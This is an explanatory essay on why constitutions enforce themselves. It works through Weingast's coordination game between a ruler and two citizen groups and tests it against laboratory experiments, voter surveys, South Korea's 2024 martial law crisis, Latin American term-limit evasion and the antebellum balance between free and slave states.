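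Favored groups do sometimes resist. In 1798 the Federalists, who controlled the US government, made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of it, and they prosecuted newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Weingast says that President John Adams lost the 1800 election because enough Federalist voters came to see their own party's use of power as illegitimate. Adams lost by 73 electoral votes to 65, so a few such voters could have decided the result. But his government had also raised taxes to pay for an army, and people who voted against him over taxes were not defending anyone else's rights.

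### Many equilibria and one public rule

Respect for everyone's rights is only one equilibrium of the repeated game. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, S might instead rob B forever while A does nothing, or rob A while B does nothing. He might also rob both, with each group staying quiet because it expects the other to stay quiet. Citizens could also resist only some abuses, such as tolerating unfair taxes but resisting imprisonment without trial. In each case, no player gains by changing strategy alone.

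Weingast emphasizes differences among citizens, which make it hard for them to settle on one of these responses. A landowner and a merchant, for example, may disagree about which taxes are unjust. Even if both would resist the same abuse, each may doubt that the other considers it an abuse.

A constitution can reduce this doubt by defining in advance what counts as a transgression. Suppose it forbids the government to hold anyone for more than three days without a judge's order. If a prisoner from B is still held without an order on the fourth day, A knows that the government has violated the prisoner's rights. A also knows that B knows this and expects A to know it. Without the rule, A might think that the prisoner was dangerous, or worry that everybody else thought so.

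*Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, by the economist Roger Myerson, illustrates the effect with strangers sitting in a circle, each wearing a name tag. Each secretly writes down one person's name. If all the names match, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown does not change the payoffs, but everyone can now guess which name the others will write.

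Myerson then changes the payoffs so that each player gets $100 every time anyone writes that player's name. Everybody now writes his own name, however impressive the crown is. A focal point can select one equilibrium from several, but it cannot make people act against their interest given what the others are doing.

A written constitution has the same limit. In the single-round game, A does better by staying out, however the constitution is worded. The same is true of the repeated game if A's discount factor is 0.2. At 0.5, a clear rule can move the groups from an equilibrium in which they abandon each other to one in which they help each other. This gives Madison's "parchment barriers" a more exact meaning. Some written limits fail because no pattern of resistance would be worthwhile, and others because people have not come to expect one another to resist. Better drafting or publicity can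 help only with the second problem.

The scope of a law matters as well as its clarity. In *Missing Discussions* (2024), Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr try to explain why the Islamic political tradition apparently developed no theory of institutional constraints on rulers. In their model, divine law covers some policies and leaves others open. For example, it might set a 10 percent tax on particular goods without fully specifying how the ruler may spend the revenue. Every taxpayer can recognize a 15 percent tax as an abuse, but they may disagree about whether building a new palace is one. The more policies the law covers, the easier it is for people to identify abuses and resist them together.

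A ruler may sometimes want his supporters to be able to act together. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* considers a leader who needs supporters to win power. Once he has won, he will be tempted to break his promises to them, and they know this in advance. If he gives them a court or council where they can judge together how he treats each of them, his promises become more believable, and he may recruit more supporters than a rival who accepts no limits.

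### England and other pacts

Weingast applies the game to England, where the Tories and Whigs correspond to A and B. James II attacked both, which gave them a common interest in removing him. The settlement of 1689 then listed royal actions that both parties would treat as violations. A later king who suspended a law without Parliament's consent, for example, could expect opposition even from people who disliked that law.

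Most of the Bill of Rights restated older law, but on this reading that does little to weaken Weingast's argument. Even an old list of transgressions can work as a focal point, though it has to be public and widely accepted.

The game fits this case imperfectly because it leaves out William's foreign army, which helped the two parties defeat James. William's landing probably made joining the revolt less risky and gave people a public signal to act. It is hard to tell how much the parties' agreement would have achieved without him.

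Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that crises often produce constitutions, again using the Glorious Revolution as a main example. A possible reason, based on the game, is that the favored group does well by staying quiet in ordinary times, whereas a crisis can threaten both groups at once. A crisis can also convince people that the old expectations no longer hold.

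Weingast extends the argument to **elite pacts**, which are agreements among the leaders of rival groups about how to share or limit power. For such a pact to last, each side must be better off with it than without it and must be willing to defend the other side's rights. For instance, after Venezuela's dictator fell in 1958, the leaders of the three main non-Communist parties agreed to respect the coming election and to give the losers a share of government posts. A losing party could accept the result because the winner had publicly promised not to shut it out. The pact left out the Communists, who had also opposed the dictator.

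The balance rule between slave and free states was another such pact. It defined a transgression as admitting states in a way that cost the South its veto. But the country kept acquiring land. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* notes that three major crises before the Civil War were over how to extend the rule to territories it did not yet cover. A pact that leads people to expect the same response in familiar cases can still give them little guidance in new ones.

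The English barons tried something more explicit in 1215. Magna Carta allowed them to choose 25 of their number to enforce it. If King John broke the charter and did not make amends within 40 days, the 25 could seize his castles and lands with the help of "the whole community of the land". Everyone could know from the charter what to resist, when to start and whom to follow. But the barons kept hold of London, John appealed to the pope, and the pope annulled the charter within three months. Civil war followed. John apparently expected to do better by fighting than by obeying, despite the clear procedure for resisting him. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (2016) applies the economic theory of self-enforcing constitutions to the charter, as other scholars had already done for medieval Genoa and modern Spain.

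### Related theories of self-enforcing rules

Hardin's 1989 essay "Why a Constitution?" is a standard reference for the idea that constitutions coordinate people, and Ordeshook developed it further in 1992. Weingast's game adds a reason for citizens to accept the losses that come with punishing a ruler, even when some of them would gain in the short run by letting him break the rules.

Hadfield and Weingast describe the 1997 game as a formal version of the idea that constitutions are self-enforcing pacts among diverse groups. They trace that idea to several writers, including Ordeshook and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski argued that parties accept electoral defeat because they expect another chance.

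An example with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. Suppose office is worth 10 a term, the losing party has an even chance of winning each later election, and its discount factor from one term to the next is 0.8. Waiting is worth 5 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 20, and permanent power, starting now, is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. A coup with a 0.3 chance of success is worth at most 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the party waits.

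But the loser gains nothing by waiting for the next election if the winner is going to cancel it. The loser will wait only if something makes the winner hold it. In Weingast's game, the threat of resistance can do this, provided that the winner's own voters would treat a cancelled election as a transgression and join the opposition in resisting it.

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) apply similar reasoning to a market with no government. Two buyers regularly buy from one seller. Suppose each pays 10 for a delivery that costs the seller 5, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. The seller saves 5 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer refuses to buy next time, the seller loses a profit of 5, which is worth 4.5 today, so the seller still gains by cheating. If both refuse, the loss is worth 9 today, so the seller is better off not cheating.

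The buyers have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each judges deliveries by standards that the other cannot fully reproduce, so they need what Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic", a public system for classifying actions as wrongful or not. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court could provide it. The elders would not have to punish anyone, since the buyers punish cheating themselves by staying away from the seller.

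The unharmed buyer gives up a purchase she wanted by joining the punishment, so she needs a reason beyond agreement. In the model, she joins to show that the common rules still serve her interests. If she kept buying, the others would conclude that joint punishment was over, and the seller could safely cheat her next. A has the same reason to help B.

This also explains why such rules need some of the qualities people associate with law. General rules let each buyer expect some protection in return for punishing on someone else's behalf. Stable rules make a buyer's choice today a guide to what she will do tomorrow. Open procedures let people with unusual complaints have them covered by the shared rules. Hadfield and Weingast mention medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had legal order without central enforcement.

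Resisting a ruler is harder than boycotting a seller. An unharmed buyer who joins a boycott risks one purchase, while a person who joins a failed revolt may lose her freedom. The seller in this model also cannot arrest one buyer or bribe the other. The market example shows that people can enforce rules without a government, but it understates how hard this is when the government breaks the rules.

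### Can the theory explain anything?

Because the game has so many equilibria, the theory can seem to fit any outcome. A historian can explain a ruler's good behavior by saying that citizens had coordinated against abuses, and his bad behavior by saying that they had failed to. It is hard to show that either explanation is wrong, because few records show what people expected.

Myerson defends theories of this kind with an example from the economist Kaushik Basu. A visitor on a one-day trip to a city gets out of a taxi with nobody else around. She might pay because the driver would fight her for the fare. But if he threatened to fight a passing pedestrian for the same amount, we would not expect the pedestrian to pay. The money at stake and the harm a fight would do are the same in both cases. The results differ because people share an idea of who owes what to whom. A theory that allowed only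 one equilibrium would have to predict the same result for both.

This shows that a theory of institutions needs multiple equilibria, but not that coordination explains any particular event. To test whether it does, researchers have to find out what people expected beforehand or control the payoffs themselves, as Cason and Mui did in the laboratory.

Weingast's game rules out some outcomes. For example, with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.2, A never helps B, whatever the constitution's terms. The game also suggests that violations will be more common when rulers can single out a small group, reward everyone else or blur the definition of a violation. If a ruler obeyed limits he would gain by breaking, even though nobody expected resistance, that would be evidence against the theory, unless he had another reason to obey, such as conscience.

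The political scientist Terry Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that rational-choice theories, which explain politics by people's pursuit of their own goals, make institutions look too benign and treat power as peripheral. This criticism applies less to Weingast's game than to most such theories, because its equilibria include one in which the ruler and one group exploit the other group. But the game does not explain how groups A and B came to be the players. If the only players were the North and the South, the balance rule would count as a success in the model, whatever it did to enslaved people.

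### Groups are made of individuals

In the game, A is a single actor that compares 8 with 7. A real group may have a million members, and each has a reason to stay home and let the others take the risk. Suppose a member has a discount factor of 0.9 and the same payoffs as A in the example. Defending B would save her 3 a round from the next round on, which is worth 3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 27, and joining lowers her payoff by 1. If she cares only about these payoffs, she joins only when she sees at least a 1 in 27 chance that her joining will decide the outcome. Five powerful nobles might each see such a chance, but one protester among a million would not.

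The theory therefore applies most directly to small numbers of leaders, such as barons, party bosses or generals. Members of a large group need an additional personal reason to take part, which a union or a church can provide because people who stay away may lose their friends' respect. Some people also resist because they think it is right, whether or not their own presence changes anything.

How people organize matters too. In Desierto and Koyama's *The political power of civil society*, politically powerful people can weaken a ruler directly by joining the opposition, while ordinary citizens can only make the country harder to govern, which may eventually persuade the powerful to change sides. The most effective organizations include both kinds of people. In Weingast's terms, whether group A can act as one player depends partly on who belongs to it.

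A group also has to stop its members from making private deals with the ruler. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites often rely on the state to discipline members who break ranks, even though they are trying to deter that same state. S can exploit this by not punishing members of A who side with him. He then needs to pay only those members, which is cheaper than paying the whole group.

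S is also made up of many people. A ruler who wants to imprison B's leaders needs police officers to arrest them and jailers to hold them. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, find that limits on a ruler hold better when officials who carry out illegal orders are more likely to be punished, although punishment alone is not enough. An official given such an order has to guess whether the ruler will stay in power and what other officials will do, much as A has to guess what B will do.

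## Do people resist violations together in practice?

Researchers have looked for joint resistance in the laboratory, in surveys of voters and in recent constitutional crises.

### Weingast's game with paid students

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had students at one American and one Australian university play the game for money. Each group had a leader, who stood for the ruler, and two responders, who stood for the two groups of citizens. If the leader robbed one responder and gave the other a share, his own earnings rose from 6 to 8 a round, the favored responder's rose from 8 to 9, and the victim's fell from 8 to 2. As in Weingast's version, he failed only if both responders challenged him. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Person 1" and did not mention rulers or rights.

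Cason and Mui varied how long the groups stayed together and whether the responders could send each other a message about what they intended to do. The messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them. In all, 378 students played the repeated versions, and another 144 had played an earlier version in which the groups changed every round. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when the students were still learning. Joint resistance means both responders challenged an attempt to rob one of them.

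| How long groups lasted | Leader violated rights: no messages | Leader violated rights: messages | Joint resistance: no messages | Joint resistance: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random length, eight rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

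Repetition alone helped less than Weingast's solution would suggest. Violations fell clearly in groups that lasted fifty rounds. But without messages, groups that lasted a random number of rounds did not do reliably better than groups that met once, even though they come closest to his indefinitely repeated game.

One reason is that leaders retaliated, and fear of becoming the next victim evidently kept many favored responders quiet. In nine of the eight-round games in which violations became routine, only the favored responder challenged the leader in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that responder his next victim. Cason and Mui then shuffled the responders' labels every round, so that a leader could not tell who had challenged him. Favored responders now challenged 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

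Messages reduced violations in every version, although the evidence is weaker for the eight-round games. The favored responder's promise mattered most. Across the four versions with messages, both responders challenged in 59 percent of cases when both had promised to, in 19 percent when only the favored responder had, and in 2 percent when only the victim had. Victims can be expected to want to resist, so the favored responder learns little from their promises. Promises to challenge would mean little among purely selfish players, so some of the students must have disliked seeing someone else robbed.

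Violation rates also varied widely among groups that played under the same rules, from 10 percent to 94 percent across sessions with fifty rounds and messages. A game with several equilibria could produce this spread, but so could differences among the students.

In some ways, the experiment makes resistance easier than it is in real life. Only two people had to agree, they could talk in private, and in at least one version a failed challenge cost ten cents. Cason and Mui expect real leaders to try to read people's messages, and cite China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names. On the other hand, an injustice worth ten cents probably makes people less angry than a stolen election does.

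### Voters and their own party

A voter whose party's candidate breaks democratic rules is in much the same position as the favored responder. She gets the policies she wants if she tolerates the violation, and resisting it means voting for the other party.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, measured how many Americans would vote against undemocratic candidates. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. These candidates lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share on average, but only 3.5 percent when the candidates' parties and policies were combined as they usually are in real elections. Only about 13.1 percent of respondents would switch to the other party's candidate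 because their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient toward undemocratic candidates from their own party.

A simplified version of Graham and Svolik's model shows why polarization makes this worse. Suppose a voter stands at 5.5 on a ten-point policy scale, and her dissatisfaction with a candidate is the square of the distance between them. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, her dissatisfaction is 2.25 with the first and 0.25 with the second, so she prefers the second. If he plans to ignore the courts, which adds 4, her dissatisfaction with him rises to 4.25 and she switches to the first. Now suppose the candidates stand at 1 and 9. Her dissatisfaction is 20.25 with the first and 12.25 with the second, or 16.25 if the second plans to ignore the courts. She objects to the plan as much as before, but she votes for him because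 his opponent's policies are even further from her own.

People may behave differently in a survey than in a voting booth, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In May 2017, the night before a special election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many Montanans had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those of people who voted after the news broke. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines. He won, and Montanans later elected him governor.

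A small punishment can still matter in a close race. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that in 2022, Republican candidates for statewide office who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election did roughly two to three percentage points worse than other Republicans. One of them, Kari Lake, lost the race for governor of Arizona by less than one point.

Later research challenges the idea that voters knowingly trade democracy for policy. Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) reports survey experiments in the United States and 22 other countries. People tended to see a politician's undemocratic behavior as democratic when it served policies they liked, and ordinary behavior as undemocratic when they disliked the policies. This is a serious problem for Weingast's solution, which requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a transgression. Graham and Svolik's respondents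 could mostly recognize undemocratic practices when asked about them directly, so the disagreement may arise mainly when a policy is at stake.

Expectations about the other party also affect whether voters resist violations. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that American partisans greatly overestimate how willing their opponents are to break democratic rules. Partisans who learned the truth became less willing to break the rules themselves. A voter who expects the other party to cheat sees little point in punishing her own party for cheating first. If this is right, accurate information could move some voters toward a better equilibrium without changing their values.

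### A date that everyone knows

Even people who agree on what counts as an abuse need to know when to act. A shopkeeper who has to pay bribes may think the government is corrupt, while a farmer who has just got a new road thinks it is doing well. Neither knows what the rest of the country has seen, so neither can tell whether a protest would attract a crowd.

Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) argues that elections help citizens resist together in two ways. First, the electoral calendar and rules are public, so if the government cancels a vote, everyone learns of the violation at the same time. Second, the result combines what citizens have seen separately. Suppose each of 10,000 voters independently has a 40 percent chance of a good experience with a bad government, and votes accordingly. The government will receive about 4,000 votes and almost never more than 4,200. No single voter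 could be sure that the government was bad, but the result makes it clear to all of them. If the ruler loses and stays in office, the people who voted against him know how large a majority they are.

Fearon recognizes that subtle fraud weakens this signal, since a voter cannot easily tell a narrow victory won by fraud from a real one. Outside organizations can help by checking the count and announcing what they find. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* reports that protests after elections are more likely and last longer when international observers have criticized the vote. This fits Fearon's argument, but observers presumably criticize the worst elections most, and those might have caused more protest even without the criticism.

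### Unions and parties

An organization can do much of what scattered citizens find hard. A union's members know one another, its staff watch for violations, and it can call everyone out on strike on the same day.

*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), by the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compared six political rights across the world and found that governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties more where constitutions protected them. There was no such association for rights that people use individually, such as freedom of movement. Chilton and Versteeg argue that a constitutional right to organize helps create organizations with a reason and the means to defend it. A union can resist being banned, but someone who is stopped from traveling may have to resist alone.

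The causation could also run the other way, because a country with strong unions is more likely to put union rights in its constitution. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to reduce this problem, but nobody can assign constitutions at random. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), they add that even the rights of organizations usually slow a determined government rather than stop it.

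An organization that can defend itself may also decline to defend others. Tunisia's main labor federation shared a Nobel Peace Prize for helping, in 2013, to rescue the country's transition to democracy. When President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, the federation at first cautiously accepted the suspension. By the time it turned against him, he had taken control of much of the state.

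### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a televised address late on December 3, 2024. He accused the opposition parties, which held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, of activities against the state. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Helicopters brought armed soldiers to the Assembly building.

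South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it, so the opposition knew it had to gather 151 members to vote. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked the public to come. Thousands did, and some of them blocked military vehicles. Lawmakers climbed the fences to get past the police, while aides inside piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Less than three hours after President Yoon declared martial law, 190 members voted unanimously to end it, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. Yoon gave in about three hours later.

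The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote with their full force. Some broke windows and entered the building, but they did not clear the chamber. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he did not obey. Yoon denied giving such orders. Another officer said he had told reinforcements heading to the Assembly not to cross a bridge on the way.

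In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It found that his decree had no legal grounds, and it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police doing their jobs half-heartedly. An officer who obeyed was safe if Yoon won, but a crowd, television cameras and an approaching vote all made that less likely.

Yoon's party behaved much as Graham and Svolik's findings about voters would suggest. Only 18 of its 108 members voted to lift martial law that night, although the trial court later found that Yoon had also planned to arrest their party leader. The opposition had enough seats to lift it without them, but impeachment required 200 votes, more than the opposition had. On December 7 nearly all of Yoon's party refused to take part, and the motion failed because only 195 votes were cast. A week later, with huge crowds outside, it passed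 by 204 votes to 85, with support from at least 12 members of his party. Lee won the June 2025 presidential election with 49 percent of the vote, but the candidate of Yoon's party, who had opposed the impeachment, still received 41 percent.

Yoon also resisted the courts. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* reports that his security service barricaded the presidential residence against investigators in January 2025. Investigators arrested him on a second attempt later that month. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that he was the first sitting president of South Korea to face arrest and indictment.

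In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the special prosecutor has asked for the death penalty. The appeals court plans to rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). His only final sentence so far, which the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026, is seven years for obstructing his arrest, denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, and related crimes. In December an appeals court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

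Courts have punished the people around him too. The former defense minister received 30 years for the insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports the reduced sentence of a minister who had told his subordinates to prepare to carry out the decree, including by checking how much room the prisons had. These sentences came too late to influence anyone in December 2024, but South Korean officials already had a precedent. In 1996 a court had convicted former president Chun Doo-hwan over his 1979 coup and the 1980 massacre of protesters in Gwangju, although he received a pardon the following year. The new sentences give officials another reason to hesitate if a president issues such a decree again.

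### Term limits in Latin America

Several Latin American presidents have stayed on despite term limits without meeting enough resistance to stop them, even though a term limit ought to be an ideal focal point. Terms are easy to count, and the date on which a president has to leave is known years in advance.

El Salvador's constitution makes insurrection an obligation if anyone violates the rule on alternation in the presidency. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its majority in the legislature to replace the judges of the country's highest constitutional court, and the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term. He won in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. In July 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

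The constitution specified when citizens should rebel, but many Salvadorans supported Bukele because his mass arrests had broken the gangs that used to terrorize them. Some others were probably afraid, since the government had suspended basic legal protections during the arrests.

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed presidents two terms, and in February 2016 a narrow majority of voters rejected a proposal to let President Evo Morales run again. The constitutional court let him run anyway in 2017, ruling that term limits violated his human rights. Protests followed but did not keep him off the ballot. After the October 2019 election, the opposition accused him of fraud, and people protested for weeks. Police units mutinied, the head of the army suggested that Morales resign, and he did. The disputed count mobilized people more than the court's ruling had, much as Fearon's theory would predict.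 But researchers later disputed the statistical evidence of fraud that international observers had published, so a public signal can unite people even if it is inaccurate.

Resistance has sometimes worked. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to the Congress building after senators met privately to approve re-election, and the president gave up the plan. Colombia's constitutional court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and he obeyed. Versteeg and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found that about a third of presidents worldwide who reached the end of their term limits since 2000 tried to stay longer. Most used legal procedures such as amendments and court rulings rather than openly ignoring the constitution. Public resistance stopped more of them than courts did.

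### Why Seoul and San Salvador differed

Yoon and Bukele both claimed that they were acting legally, but Yoon's violation was easier for citizens to recognize. He sent soldiers to parliament by helicopter to stop a vote while the country watched, and people could understand what was happening without legal training. Bukele got a court ruling. Such a ruling gives a president's supporters a reason to think that no violation has taken place, and it leaves his opponents with no obvious day on which to act.

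The opponents in Seoul also controlled the Assembly and could end martial law with a single vote, so a crowd had to hold out for only a few hours. In El Salvador, Bukele's party controlled both the legislature and the court. Popularity mattered as well. Yoon's approval rating was around 20 percent before he declared martial law, while Bukele's was above 80 percent.

It is hard to know how much each of these differences contributed, because they all favored the same outcome. South Korea is also richer, and many of its citizens remember military rule. We also can't tell from these cases how often clear rules work. A president who expects resistance may never try to break a rule, so the cases where rules work best produce no crisis to study.

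Honduras gives a closer comparison, because two challenges to the same rule drew different responses. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and threatened officials with removal if they proposed changing this. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya pushed for a vote on rewriting the constitution, which his opponents took to be a plan for re-election. Congress, the Supreme Court and much of his own party turned against him, and soldiers illegally flew him to Costa Rica. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the term limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 with the support of his party and the army. Large protests followed the disputed election, and security forces killed at least 16 people. The party and the army continued to back Hernández, who stayed in office for another four years.

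## Why do some constitutional bargains last and others break?

Honduras kept its ban on re-election for thirty-three years, longer than most constitutions last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) traces the constitutional history of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts 792 constitutions, of which 192 were still in force. It estimates that the average constitution lasts 17 years, half end by age 18, and 19 percent reach age 50. The average is about 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

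### What counts as a failure

Elkins and colleagues consider a constitution to have ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. By this rule, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation rather than amending them, because its framers ignored the Articles' amendment procedure.

The rule is easy to apply, but a constitutional document and a political bargain do not always end together. Sweden replaced a 165-year-old constitution in 1974 and stayed a democracy. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his dictatorship, although later governments amended it heavily. The count can also miss a breakdown. Elkins and colleagues treat the US Constitution as unbroken since 1789, even though eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861 and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.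 Weingast uses those events as his main example of constitutional failure.

Alberts and colleagues report a half-life of sixteen years, for democratic constitutions only. In an article on the Supreme Court, Mittal and Weingast attribute the same figure to Elkins and colleagues but describe it as the life of the median democracy. If the figure counts replaced constitutions, as the first description suggests, it exaggerates how often democracy itself breaks down.

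### Three conditions for lasting

Mittal and Weingast (2013) try to explain why some constitutions last despite these odds. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) lists their theory's three conditions. A constitution has to lower the stakes of politics, help citizens coordinate against violations, and allow for change over time. Weingast calls the first the limit condition, meaning that lasting constitutions keep the stakes of losing power low enough for powerful groups to tolerate. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* calls the second and third the consensus condition and the adaptation condition.

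An example with invented numbers shows how the limit condition works. Suppose the winners of an election could take 60 units of wealth from a group that lost. A revolt would cost the group 20 and have an even chance of preventing the loss. Revolting would save half the loss on average, so the group revolts only if it expects to lose more than 40. It will fight over a loss of 60 but accept a loss of 30. A constitution that caps the loss at 30 therefore prevents a revolt, provided the group expects the winners to obey the cap. If the group sees an even chance that they will ignore it and take 60, it expects to lose 45, and it fights. A group too weak to revolt has to accept any loss, so the others have no reason under the limit condition to protect it.

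The consensus condition comes from Weingast's game, in which citizens need a focal point to agree on what counts as a transgression. Jacobi and colleagues think one clause can serve both conditions. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the national government to take private property without fair compensation. It limited what owners could lose to a hostile majority, and it gave them a shared definition of an abuse when few state constitutions offered one.

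The adaptation condition matters because a bargain that suits everybody in one decade may threaten somebody in the next, after prices or populations have changed. The groups then need a way to reach a new bargain that each prefers to wrecking the constitution. The Articles of Confederation made this nearly impossible because an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states. When Congress asked for a 5 percent tax on imports as security for foreign loans, Rhode Island blocked it. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) argue in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* that the new Constitution allowed Americans to strike such bargains, usually by passing laws and occasionally by amendment.

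The lifespan data give this condition some support. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is fairly hard to amend. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit easy amendment for the 200-year life of Norway's constitution. The US Constitution has lasted despite being hard to amend, perhaps because judges have reinterpreted it instead.

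However, an easily amended constitution may last because leaders can change its limits instead of discarding the whole document. In 1937, Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had similar limits amended and ran again. Elkins and colleagues count these later constitutions as survivors, even though the original limits failed to constrain the presidents.

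### Free states and slave states

Mittal and Weingast apply the theory to the early United States, where the limit condition depended on slavery. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House by counting three fifths of their enslaved population, and it required free states to return people who escaped. In the unfinished book manuscript *Institutions and Political Commitment*, Weingast (2002) argues that these clauses could not have protected slaveholders against an antislavery coalition in Congress, but that the Senate could, because the balance rule between free and slave states gave the South half the Senate's seats.

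Free and slave states first became equal in number in 1796, at eight each. In 1819 Missouri was ready to join as a slave state, with no free state to match it. The House, where the North had a majority, voted to admit Missouri only if it gradually freed its slaves, and Southerners in the Senate refused. Congress settled the dispute in 1820 by also admitting Maine, until then part of Massachusetts, as a free state. It divided the remaining western territories between free and slave, and for the next three decades it admitted new states in pairs.

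The balance ended in 1850, when Congress admitted California as a free state without a slave state to match it. That made sixteen free states and fifteen slave states. Leaders of the Democratic Party tried to restore the balance by making Kansas a slave state, but their last serious attempt failed in 1858 amid accusations of voter fraud. By 1860 the free states outnumbered the slave states eighteen to fifteen.

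Weingast gives two reasons the balance had become hard to repair. The cotton boom had raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the American West, which left few places to create new slave states. Mass immigration was also making the North grow faster than the South, so national elections increasingly depended on voters with little sympathy for slaveholders.

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying any slave state. He opposed the spread of slavery into the western territories but promised to leave it alone where it already existed. Slaveholders still felt threatened. One reason, which Grodzins and Moss describe in their study of secession, is that Lincoln had said in 1858 that stopping the spread of slavery would put it on the path to "ultimate extinction."

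Weingast argues that Lincoln's promise was not credible, even if he meant it. A Senate veto had protected slaveholders regardless of what Northerners wanted. Lincoln was asking slaveholders to trust him instead, and he could not bind the next president. In the example above, the cap was still there, but the group no longer believed it would hold.

Seven states seceded before Lincoln took office, and four more followed after fighting began in April 1861. The other four slave states, including Delaware, stayed in the Union. Enslaved people made up almost half the population of the first seven states to secede, but less than 2 percent of Delaware's. This fits the theory well, since the states with the most invested in slavery left first.

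The timing of secession is harder to explain. If the Southern senators had kept their seats, Republicans would have lacked a Senate majority, so the South could still have blocked antislavery laws for some years. Slave prices also kept rising in the 1850s, which suggests that buyers did not expect emancipation soon, even without the balance. Secession makes sense on Weingast's account only if slaveholders expected their position to worsen in the long run. They also badly misjudged the war, which ended slavery by 1865.

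The bargain was stable for the people who made it because it protected slavery. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Enslaved people had no vote and no realistic chance of overthrowing the government, so neither North nor South had to offer them anything to keep the Constitution in force.

Something similar happened after the war. Mittal and colleagues list the Compromise of 1877 among the sectional crises that Americans solved. It settled a disputed presidential election, and the new president withdrew the federal troops protecting the last Republican state governments in the South. White Southerners could accept this bargain, but it left Black Southerners without that protection. Over the following decades, Southern states took the vote away from most of them.

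### Should powerful minorities get special protection?

The South's Senate veto was a **countermajoritarian protection**, a rule that stops an elected majority from doing something it wants. A bill of rights and a seat in parliament for an unelected general are other examples.

Rodriguez and Weingast argue that people who favor majority rule should accept some of these protections. A constitution that responds more to majorities also puts more at risk for whoever loses, and a constitution "does no one any good if it quickly fails." In Chile, one of Weingast's examples, landowners feared for their property under the elected socialist president Salvador Allende and supported the coup that overthrew him in 1973.

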